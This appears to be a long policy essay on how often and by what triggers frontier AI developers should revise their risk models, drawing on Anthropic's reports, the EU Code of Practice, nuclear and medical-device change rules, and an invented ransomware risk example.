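The August report was the only one published because it was due. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview appeared less than two months after the first Risk Report, as it should when a much stronger model arrives before the next scheduled report.

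The November documents show a gap in the system. Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

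But a reader who relied on Risk Reports and system cards would have missed the finding. The next Risk Report isn't due until mid-February 2027. Anthropic's two rules for extra updates both concern individual models, so a finding about the pace of the whole company's research doesn't clearly trigger either. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising on 5 November to publish an analysis of that pace "in the coming weeks". If he keeps that promise, the analysis will close the gap before the next scheduled report does.

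Outside review adds to the delay. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The review was still a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it covered July's models. Readers also can't fully check the reviewers' work. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

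### Recurring duties in law and at other developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to review their published safety framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

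Neither SB 53's yearly review nor its quarterly summary quite requires a developer to estimate the risk again. The review covers the framework, meaning the developer's procedures, and the summary passes on whatever assessments the developer has made, so a developer could meet both deadlines with an old risk model. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents because its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than as the statute defines it. Publishing a Risk Report on time therefore doesn't by itself show that the company has complied with the law.

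The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also called for large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for new capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

A federal law could replace some of these duties. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in October 2026. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override certain state laws, including some in California.

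In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind tied evaluations to both compute and time. It aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. This kind of rule brings the next evaluation forward when training speeds up, which a fixed calendar can't do.

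### How far an estimate can drift in six months

If an estimate doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. Over a six-month interval, that is

2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8.

In the invented example, a report that correctly estimated one expected success a year would be too low by a factor of 2.8 when the next report came out six months later. If the report covered evidence only up to 30 days before publication, that evidence would be seven months old by then, and the factor would be 3.4. Without that lag, the factor would reach 1.7 if reports came out every three months and 8 if they came out yearly.

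The four-month doubling time is an assumption. It resembles published figures for the length of task that AI systems can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), for instance, puts the doubling time for that length at roughly four months. The probability of harm need not grow at the same rate. If a step of an attack already works half the time, its probability of success can double only once. A step that requires AI systems to work for a whole day might go from impossible to likely in one release, which no doubling time describes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

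The pace can change too. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a developer chose a six-month interval when its risk estimate was doubling every eight months, and so accepted growth of about 1.7-fold between reports. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same interval would allow 2.8-fold growth, which the developer never decided to accept.

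### Fast periods, quiet periods and a minimum

Critics can object that a fixed schedule prompts too little revision when AI development is fast and wastes effort when it is slow. The first objection fits 2026 well. Between the August report and mid-November, Anthropic released several new models, trained others for internal use and declared that a safety threshold had been met.

There is less recent evidence of waste in quiet periods, since there have hardly been any. But Anthropic's experience suggests that frequent deadlines can make assessments worse. Its 2023 policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months. In 2024 it changed this to every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. The company explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of testing more thoroughly and improving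 their methods. A company has an interest in loosening its own deadlines, so this explanation deserves some caution, but it is plausible, since repeating a poor method more often does little good.

A schedule can be a minimum, which is the usual reply to the charge that fixed dates are too slow. The four-year upgrade for reactors with combined licences works this way, since it only limits how long an overlooked change can stay overlooked. Anthropic's policy does too, with its extra analyses for much stronger models. I think this reply works, but it brings back the discretion that fixed dates were meant to remove, because someone at the company has to judge whether a model is "significantly more capable" and so needs an extra analysis. A wrong judgement should still come up for review within six months.

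That benefit depends on the interval being short enough for the decision at stake. A developer can calculate the longest safe interval from its margin, the factor by which its estimate can grow before reaching its limit. If the estimate doubles every four months, that interval is 4 × log₂(margin) months. In the invented example, a limit of 1.5 successes a year and a first estimate of 1 give a margin of 1.5, so the developer would need to revise about every ten weeks. A six-month interval would be safe only if the estimate started at about a third of the limit or less.

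If experts need a month to re-estimate a risk model from scratch, ten weeks is enough time for them to redo one model but not a set of nine, as in the cyber study. For a set that size, they would have to choose which parts to revisit.

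## The case for revising when a material assumption changes

A developer that can't redo nine risk models every ten weeks could use new evidence to choose which ones to revise. Every figure in a risk model depends on assumptions, such as how often criminals attack or how many victims keep backups. Assessors can write these assumptions down, watch for news that contradicts them, and revise the affected figures when a change is important enough to count as material. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes are material.

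### What the workshop agreed

Jackson and colleagues report support for this approach from their workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. The participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. But they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should trigger updates, "rather than by fixed calendar schedules alone". They gave four examples of a plausible trigger:

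- the release of a significantly more capable AI model
- the documentation of a novel attack campaign
- the results of a new capability evaluation
- the failure of a core assumption in the risk model

The word "alone" leaves room for fixed dates as a backstop. This is also expert opinion, not the result of trying both approaches on the same risk model.

A new release or attack campaign matters to a risk model only if it contradicts one of the model's assumptions, so a developer needs a list of those assumptions before it can use any of the triggers. The participants proposed a system that records the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and the assessors' confidence in them. The people who maintain the risk model could then see which assumptions a new development has probably overturned. The participants suggested watching threat intelligence reports, incident databases,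 and logs of how attackers use AI models through the developer's servers.

Little published guidance exists on this kind of upkeep. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys every stage from planning to mitigation but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the scope manageable.

### A register for the invented attack

The table shows what an assumption register might look like for the invented attack, which has 100 attempts a year and one expected success. The entries are also invented. The last column gives the value each figure would have to reach, with the others unchanged, to bring the total to 1.5 successes a year. The developer has promised to reconsider public access above that level.

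| Parameter | What it rests on | Evidence and confidence | News that would overturn it | Value that brings the total to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts: 100 a year | The same groups keep attacking at their present pace | Three years of incident reports; medium | A price cut, or a new group using automated attacks | 150 |
| Getting into the network: 0.5 | The system has no tool for scanning networks | Benchmark scores and expert estimates; high | A new tool, or a score beyond the hardest task the experts judged | 0.75 |
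| Taking control: 0.2 | The system usually fails at long chains of actions | Benchmark scores; low | A scaffold that keeps it working for hours | 0.3 |
| Extracting a payment: 0.1 | Most victims can restore their data from backups | Insurers' figures; medium | A gang that threatens to publish stolen data | 0.15 |
| Attempts don't depend on the odds of success | Convenience | None; low | More attempts soon after a step gets easier | No single value |
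| No other route to a payment exists | The analysts' knowledge of past attacks; low | Case studies; low | An attack that skipped a step | No single value |

The last column shows the people who read threat reports what to look for. Evidence that more than 15% of the victims who lose control of their networks now pay would be enough to reopen the decision on public access, while news that backups are getting worse is too vague to do so.

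Several rows in the register have nothing to do with the developer's product. A change log would not record a gang's switch to threats of publication, because nobody at the company changed anything. The register has a row for it, so news of the switch should prompt someone to review that row.

The developer can't see all the evidence it needs, however. It holds the usage logs, but insurers know who pays and the police know who reports a crime. The workshop participants likewise said that monitoring would depend on who can access each source and who has the mandate and resources to act on it. They suggested that institutions could collect incident reports and usage data and turn them into triggers for review, and some thought governments might have to coordinate this.

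Some evidence also gets weaker as it ages. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as criminals adopt it, and public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped to find them. Estimates of what AI adds to an attack therefore lose their baseline, and uplift studies with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure the difference. Each row should carry the date of its evidence, so that old evidence can prompt a review even if nothing has contradicted it.

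An assumption register is also of little use if staff fill it in for a launch and then forget it. Engineers in older industries have had this trouble with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say engineers should keep developing a safety case until they decommission the system. They also recall engineers' terms for what goes wrong, including "shelf-ware" and "paper safety", the latter for a case that only rubber-stamps a decision.

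### Deciding whether a change is material

Suppose a threat report describes a gang that steals data and threatens to publish it. The assessor finds the row for extracting a payment and re-estimates the figure at 0.13 instead of 0.1. The assessor then recalculates the total with the current value of every other figure:

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.13 = 1.3 expected successes a year.

This total is below 1.5, so the developer does not have to reconsider public access. But much of the margin is gone, so the limits in the last column for the other three figures must come down. Attempts can now rise only to about 115 a year, rather than 150, before the total reaches the limit.

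The new estimate also has a range. If the assessor thinks the payment step could succeed between 8% and 25% of the time, the total lies between 0.8 and 2.5, and whether the change is material depends on which end of that range the assessor uses. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a risk model used to enforce a limit may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while a rougher estimate may be enough for ranking safeguards. Following that advice here means using the upper end, which makes the change material.

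The ranges in current AI risk models are so wide that almost any change might count as material if judged by the upper end. Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in assumptions can lead to large differences in results when data are sparse. In the cyber estimates of Murray and colleagues, human experts sometimes put the increase in total risk more than ten times higher than simulated experts did. With an error of that size, a limit of 1.5 can't separate a safe system from an unsafe one.

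A relative test is less sensitive to this kind of error. If criminals really make 1,000 attempts a year in the example, the old total should have been 10 and the new one 13, but the ratio is still 1.3 because both totals were wrong by the same factor. A developer can therefore have some confidence in a rule such as "revise if the total has doubled" even when it has little confidence in the total itself. The rule would not detect whether the old total was already unacceptable, though, so it seems sensible to limit both the total and its growth.

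Whether a change is material also depends on what the developer uses the risk model for. Suppose the chance of getting into the network rises to 0.75 while the chance of extracting a payment falls to about 0.067. The total stays at one success a year, so neither test detects the change. But the change is material to someone who uses the model to decide which step to defend first, because they would be working from the wrong figures.

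### Rises that look small

An assessor who tests one input at a time can miss a large rise in the total. When a new release raises all three step probabilities by half, as in the earlier example, the total more than triples to 3.4 successes a year. A rule that requires revision when any single input doubles would not apply, because each probability has risen by only half. If the better odds also attract 50% more attempts, the total is about 5.1.

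The problem gets worse as assessors divide an attack into more steps. When three figures are multiplied together, a 26% rise in each doubles the product, but with ten figures a rise of about 7% in each is enough, and an expert could easily dismiss a change that small as noise.

Assessors could model the links between steps, but the work grows quickly with the number of parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that might move together from ten to 45. It takes less work to mark every row of the register that depends on the AI model's abilities and reopen all of them whenever the weights change. In the example, assessors should probably mark the payment row too, because a more capable system might find and delete the victim's backups.

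The second trap is that small increases compound. If ten changes in a row each raise the total by 10%, the estimate grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A developer that compares each new estimate only with the one before it never sees a rise of more than 10%, so a twofold trigger would never trip.

The remedy is to compare each estimate with the one on which the developer based its decision to release the system. The estimate then passes the 1.5 limit at the fifth change, when it reaches 1.61 times the original, and the twofold trigger at the eighth, when it reaches 2.14 times. If the developer instead publishes a short update after every change and measures the next rise from there, this hides the cumulative growth again. The starting point should therefore move only when assessors have revised the whole risk model and someone has made a new release decision. The developer also has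 to record numbers, because it can't add up ratings such as "low".

Triggers work least well for slow change that happens without a distinct event. In the earlier example of criminals gradually learning to use an unchanged product, attempts rise by 4% a month and the total passes 1.5 in the eleventh month. No release, campaign or evaluation marks that month, so someone has to count attempts at regular intervals to notice. Even a developer that revises only on evidence therefore has to collect that evidence on a schedule.

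### Compute multiples and what replaced them

Early developer frameworks used computing power as the trigger, as in the rules that Anthropic and Google DeepMind set in 2024 for fourfold and sixfold increases in effective compute. Compute is attractive as a trigger because it is a number, the developer can estimate it before training starts, and it has roughly tracked what AI models can do.

But it leaves out most of the changes that matter to a risk model. New tools, lower prices, wider access and criminals' new ideas need no extra training compute. Both companies partly addressed this by setting a time limit for improvements made after the main training run.

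A compute trigger also needs to compare each new model with the last one assessed, rather than with its immediate predecessor. If a developer releases two models after an assessment, each with three times the effective compute of the one before, neither meets a fourfold threshold relative to its predecessor. But the second has nine times the effective compute of the assessed model, so it passes the threshold when compared with that model.

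*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a different rule. Its illustrative safety case includes one buffer for the gains expected from a year of better scaffolding and prompting, and another for further training that uses more than 10% of the original training compute (10²⁵ of 10²⁶ operations for the hypothetical system). Once these buffers are used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The scaffolding buffer depends on a forecast, so it could run out well before the year ends if outsiders improve their scaffolds faster than expected. The developer would find out only by testing the best scaffolds available.

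Developers' current rules depend more on judgement. Anthropic now relies on dates for its Risk Reports and on its own view of whether a new model is "significantly more capable". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has committed to updating its risk domains and capability levels at least once a year. It found no formal process in the company's framework for revising the risk model when a risk is discovered after release, and scored the framework 10% for this.

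*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that commitments about triggers and thresholds also repeatedly lost their numbers. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research once referred to substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the pace of 2020 to 2024. A later version dropped the multiple and the dates and referred only to historical rates, while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

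A compute multiple that made sense for one generation of AI models can be a poor guide to the next, and a developer that finds its number was wrong should change it. But outsiders can check whether a developer has passed a numeric threshold. If the developer has only promised to act on a "significant" increase, it's hard to show that it should have acted and didn't.

### The duty to update in the EU Code

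The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed version of this approach (text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page). The chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, who may use it or other means to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

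Before putting an AI model on the market, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This comes close to requiring the "news that would overturn it" column of an assumption register, although the list covers the safety argument as a whole and not each parameter.

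The signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds, four of which roughly match the workshop's triggers.

| The workshop's trigger | Nearest ground in the Code |
|---|---|
| A significantly more capable AI model | The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially or will do so (an entirely new model needs its own report) |
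| A novel attack campaign | Serious incidents or near misses have involved the model or a similar one |
| A new capability evaluation | New developments undermine the earlier tests, improve testing methods or show that the assessment is materially wrong |
| The failure of a core assumption | One of the conditions the signatory listed has come true |

The remaining ground for revision is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Further post-training, new tools and more computing power at run time also count if they materially change the model's abilities, so the duty to revise covers more than new weights.

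Attack campaigns fit these grounds only loosely. If criminals find a new way to extort money without using AI, the ground for incidents doesn't apply because no AI model is involved. A signatory would have to conclude that the campaign made the signatory's assessment materially inaccurate, and it's more likely to do so if it has written down the assumption the campaign invalidated.

If a signatory makes a deliberate change that triggers an update, it must finish the update and the full risk assessment behind it before releasing the change, though it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. Otherwise, the update should follow within a "reasonable amount of time" after the signatory becomes aware of the grounds for it. Once the signatory has confirmed an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

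The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report immediately. Each update must include a changelog describing how and why the report has changed.

The Code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model qualifies for a lighter route for similar models. The first exception leaves a gap, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as criminals learn to use it. Signatories must still update on evidence, but only if they notice the change. They do promise to monitor their models after release, for instance by following known malware, public forums and reports from users.

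### When the developer judges its own changes

The obvious objection is that the developer decides what counts as material and gains from deciding that little does. Under the Code, the temptation is greatest just before a release, because a developer that calls its new tool a minor change can ship it the same day instead of waiting for the full risk assessment that a material change requires. The AI Office receives an updated report only after the developer decides one is due, so it may never learn of changes the developer wrongly dismissed.

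Reactor owners face a similar temptation to classify a PRA revision as maintenance and so avoid a peer review, but they have inspectors who can read the change log.

Zhu's study gives some evidence on how developers describe their revisions. It covers safety frameworks, not risk models, but the same companies write both. Across eight revisions for which the developer published some account of its changes, readers could not properly identify 64% of the 392 material changes from that account. This figure includes changes that the developer mentioned only in general terms, and without them the share is 30%.

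Zhu traced twelve revisions and found 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. By the strict measure, developers left 70% of weakened commitments out of their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

The study has a serious limitation because no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The other coders were language models, and their agreement with Zhu's final codes on whether a developer had announced a change fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. The general direction of the findings held when the coder changed. Zhu does not claim that companies hide these changes on purpose, and the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added. Either way, someone relying on the company's account may not learn of the changes.

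The Code includes some protection against self-serving judgements. To meet the Code's rule on responsibilities, a signatory can, among other things, assign risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. It must also give a number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the lighter route for similar models applies. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

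An outside evaluator can discover that a model has become more capable even if the developer called the change minor. The evaluator is less likely to notice a price cut, or a new scaffold that only some customers have.

A register with the limits written in beforehand would give stronger protection. If a developer has agreed that the argument for release fails when attackers can extract a payment more than 15% of the time, it can't easily argue later that 20% is a minor change. An outsider with insurance data could raise the alarm without seeing the whole risk model. The workshop participants favoured this sort of division, with developers building at least the baseline risk models and outside evaluators using independent information to check or challenge them. They also wanted a rule that no organisation may sell services to a developer and later audit it.

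The developer would also have to record the changes it judged immaterial, with the recalculated total for each. Otherwise an auditor could not tell whether the developer had missed an update it should have made. The developer could share this record without publishing details that would help attackers. The participants supported sharing general findings widely and restricting detailed scenarios and figures to trusted technical bodies.

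Developers can still loosen the limits later. Zhu argues that a changelog of the kind the Code asks for can satisfy the rules with a general line about what changed, and that developers should have to list each material change to their frameworks and its direction. The same requirement would suit a register. Of the revisions Zhu traced, Anthropic had published a marked-up version of one. The markings showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed two.

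A developer can still understate an estimate. When the limit for the payment step is known to be 0.15, an assessor under pressure to approve a release can settle on 0.14, and nobody could easily prove the figure wrong. This is a good reason to ask outside experts for their own estimate whenever the developer's figure falls just below a limit. That would take far fewer experts than reviewing every change, and it would direct them to the cases where the developer has most to gain from a low figure.

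## The case for assessing a range of changes in advance

A developer that works from a change log, a calendar or a list of triggers starts revising its risk model only after something has happened. If it releases new models every few weeks, it may never catch up. It could instead do much of the work beforehand by describing a range of future versions of its system and showing that the risk from all of them would be acceptable. It could then make changes within that range without a new assessment, and revise the risk model only when the system is about to leave that range.

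*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a version of this for AI developers. A company first chooses a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It then uses a risk model to find the capabilities at which an AI model would exceed that limit, and the safeguards that would keep the risk below it. Staff then compare each new AI model with those capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. Choosing the limit early also makes it harder for a company to accept a higher risk once a product is finished.

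Murray and colleagues have already estimated the total cyber risk if AI could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks, which no system could do when they ran their experiments.

### A range for the invented attack

If the developer in the invented example can justify raising its limit from 1.5 to 3 expected successes a year, three times the present estimate, it could then set a ceiling for each figure.

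| Figure | Present value | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 150 |
| Getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Taking control | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Extracting a payment | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Expected successes a year | 1 | 2.93 |

Any system that stays under all four ceilings stays under three successes a year, even if every figure rises at once. Assessors therefore don't need to know how strongly improvements at different steps are correlated.

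However, the ceilings also exclude some acceptable systems. If the chance of extracting a payment rose to 0.2 and nothing else changed, the total would be only 2, but the developer would have to reassess the system because it would be outside the range. A developer can avoid some of these reassessments by leaving the most room for the figures it expects to change. If it plans price cuts, for example, it could raise the ceiling on attempts and lower another.

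The range also needs non-numerical conditions, such as no tools that act on live systems and no downloadable weights, to keep the system within the scenarios the assessors considered.

### Plant changes that need no prior approval

US reactor owners work under a rule of this kind, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59). It lets them change a plant or its procedures, and run tests, without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to amend the licence. They must provide the required specifications beforehand in the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and evaluates whether its equipment would work as intended.

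The owner can't use the permission if the change would require new technical specifications, which are part of the licence, or if the change meets any of eight criteria, which the table groups into five.

| The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would | A counterpart in the invented attack |
|---|---|
| More than minimally raise the frequency of an accident in the report, or the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | More attempts, or a higher probability at any step |
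| More than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident or malfunction | A larger average loss per success |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | A route to payment that the risk model lacks |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material | Passing the limit of three successes, or raising it |
| Depart from the report's method of evaluation | Putting an AI model in the place of human experts |

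The criterion on methods prevents an owner from making room for a change by recalculating in a way that gives a more favourable answer. The owner can alter part of a method only if the results stay essentially the same or are more conservative. It can adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. An AI developer would need the same restriction, because switching to a method that gives lower estimates is the easiest way to stay inside a range.

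The word "minimal" dates from the late 1990s. The earlier test was whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". According to NRC (1999), the commissioners told staff in 1998 to allow minimal increases in the new version.

Under this wording, a long run of minimal increases could add up to a large one. The rule treats the safety report as already including the changes the owner has made since its last update, so each increase counts from the plant as it now stands. The barrier limits guard against such a buildup better, because an owner can't change them without an amendment.

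The owner must keep a written evaluation of why each change needed no amendment, and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Inspectors can therefore check the owner's decisions not to request an amendment. The rule may change, since an executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale.

Like the exemption of maintenance changes from peer review, the permission depends on a full initial review, here the NRC's licensing of the whole plant.

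### Medical devices that change under a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give a similar permission for medical devices, including software that its maker expects to retrain. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Once the FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without the new submissions they would otherwise require.

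The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled software recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test images.

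If the new version fails that test, the maker can't release it under the plan. A new use that the plan doesn't mention, such as finding tumours, falls under the FDA's ordinary rules for changed devices.

Section 515C also deals with gradual drift. Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes, so a series of small modifications can't become the new standard for other products.

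A general-purpose AI developer could write such a plan for some of its changes. For example, it could commit in advance to retraining a filter every month and releasing the result only if it blocks at least as many dangerous requests as before. It could do the same for price cuts or longer running times. Such a plan is poorly suited to new weights, because it has to describe each modification and its test, and a developer training a more capable model doesn't know in advance everything the model will be able to do.

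### Models similar to one already assessed

An appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (text hosted by the Future of Life Institute) gives developers a narrower permission. They can treat a new model more lightly if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

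The reference model must usually have passed the Code's full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 can qualify without that assessment. In both cases, the developer must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet these conditions for the risk in question:

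- the developer foresees no materially different scenario for how the harm could happen
- on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk
- no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially raise the risk

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation before release and no published summary of its Model Report. The developer also doesn't have to give evaluators free access, and it can skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified. It must still write a Model Report that justifies using the lighter route.

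Siméon Campos, a co-author of the cyber estimates, gives the example in *The EU Code of Practice* of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together, as Anthropic might with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that the large model is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them.

The permission ends if the reference model loses its status. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A developer probably can't keep using each new model as the reference for a slightly stronger one, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment.

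This provision sensibly concentrates scarce effort on the strongest model, but it gives almost no help with assessing that model, since nothing already assessed is as capable. The comparison can also miss risks that don't depend on capability. A smaller model is usually cheaper to run, so criminals could make more attempts with it, and benchmark scores would not show this. A careful developer might consider price under the last condition, which covers any other reasonable grounds for thinking that the risk has risen.

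### How long a margin lasts

A developer could also set one limit on the total instead of separate ceilings. In the invented example, the assessment holds for up to three times the current estimate of one success a year. If each update adds 10% to the previous estimate, the total after *n* updates is 1.1ⁿ successes a year. That is 2.85 after the eleventh update and 3.14 after the twelfth, when the assessment no longer holds.

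At Anthropic's pace in the summer of 2026, one update every five weeks, twelve updates would take about 14 months. If the estimate doubled every four months instead, a threefold margin would last just over six months.

The developer has to know how much each update adds, and small errors build up. If each update adds 15% but the developer records 10%, the total passes 3 at the eighth update, when the developer believes it is only 2.14. So even with a margin on the total, the developer still has to estimate each change, though the estimate can be rougher. Ceilings on measurable quantities save more work, because staff only have to check that each quantity is still below its limit.

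Capability can also jump. A release like the one in the earlier example, which raised the total 3.4-fold, would use up the whole margin at once. If the developer tests the system before release, it can still hold the release back and do a full assessment. The margin gives less protection against changes the developer doesn't control, such as a much better scaffold built by an outsider, because the system is already in use when the jump happens.

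A wider margin would allow for larger jumps, but the developer would have to justify it. A developer that wants permission for ten successes a year must show that ten would be acceptable, or add safeguards now against abilities the system doesn't yet have. Those safeguards would restrict customers, perhaps unnecessarily.

The EU Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people bypass. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so each developer chooses its own margin and defends it in the Model Report.

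### When the estimate is only a lower bound

Using a margin means assuming that the starting estimate is roughly right. But Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants warned that many current risk models may give only a lower bound, because they cover only a few of a very large number of scenarios. A lower bound is a weak basis for setting a limit. Jackson and colleagues also find no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where the lists of attack methods are relatively mature.

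Suppose the risk model in the example omits a second kind of attack that also succeeds once a year. The true total is then 2 successful attacks a year. If both kinds grow by 10% with each update, the true total passes 3 at the fifth update. The developer's recorded total is then 1.61, and the developer would expect it to pass 3 only after seven more updates.

One remedy is to build several risk models on different assumptions, as Jackson and colleagues recommend, and measure the margin from the highest estimate. If three models gave present totals of 1, 1.4 and 2.2, the permission would run out at the fourth update instead of the twelfth. This margin better reflects uncertainty about the risk, though all three models could still omit the same attack.

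Alternatively, a developer can avoid absolute estimates. Under the EU's provision, it needs to show only that a new model is no more dangerous than an existing one, which it can do without knowing how dangerous either is. Any scenario missing from the first assessment will also be missing from the second, but a similar model adds little risk from that scenario unless it attracts many more users.

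Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions alongside other considerations, but not determine them. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Assessment in advance would strengthen that incentive, because a company that halves its starting estimate doubles its apparent margin and so doubles the amount of change it can make before anyone reassesses the risk.

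### What a revision costs

The best argument for this approach is that there may be too few people to do anything else. If the nine human experts in the cyber study had estimated all nine scenarios one after another instead of just one, at up to a month of part-time work per scenario, they could have taken nine months. At its summer pace, Anthropic would have released about eight rounds of new models in that time.

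That count excludes the work of four experts, who helped choose the scenarios over several rounds, and the specialist review of each of the nine baselines.

Testing also takes time. The EU Code suggests that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. The gap between Anthropic's two rounds of releases in September 2026 was three weeks. A developer can run tests in parallel and start them before training ends, but a full set of evaluations for every release would leave little spare time.

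Workshop participants worried that both risk modelling and AI evaluation are under-resourced and will struggle to keep up with new risks. They noted that people who know both a field such as biology and how AI works in practice are especially scarce. Regulators are also under-resourced. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

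Modellers could reduce the work by sharing parts of their models. If several groups used the same description of how a ransomware gang works, they would not each have to build and update their own. MITRE ATT&CK makes this possible in cybersecurity, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

Assessing a range of changes in advance saves expert time only if the first assessment lasts. A month of expert work is well spent if the range covers a year of updates. If a release falls outside the range after six weeks, the experts have to start again, having done about as much work as they would have for a single system.

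### AI models in place of experts

Using AI models to simulate experts could make revision much quicker and easier, which would weaken the case for revising rarely. An assessor could have new estimates within a day of a release, without finding nine specialists who have a month available.

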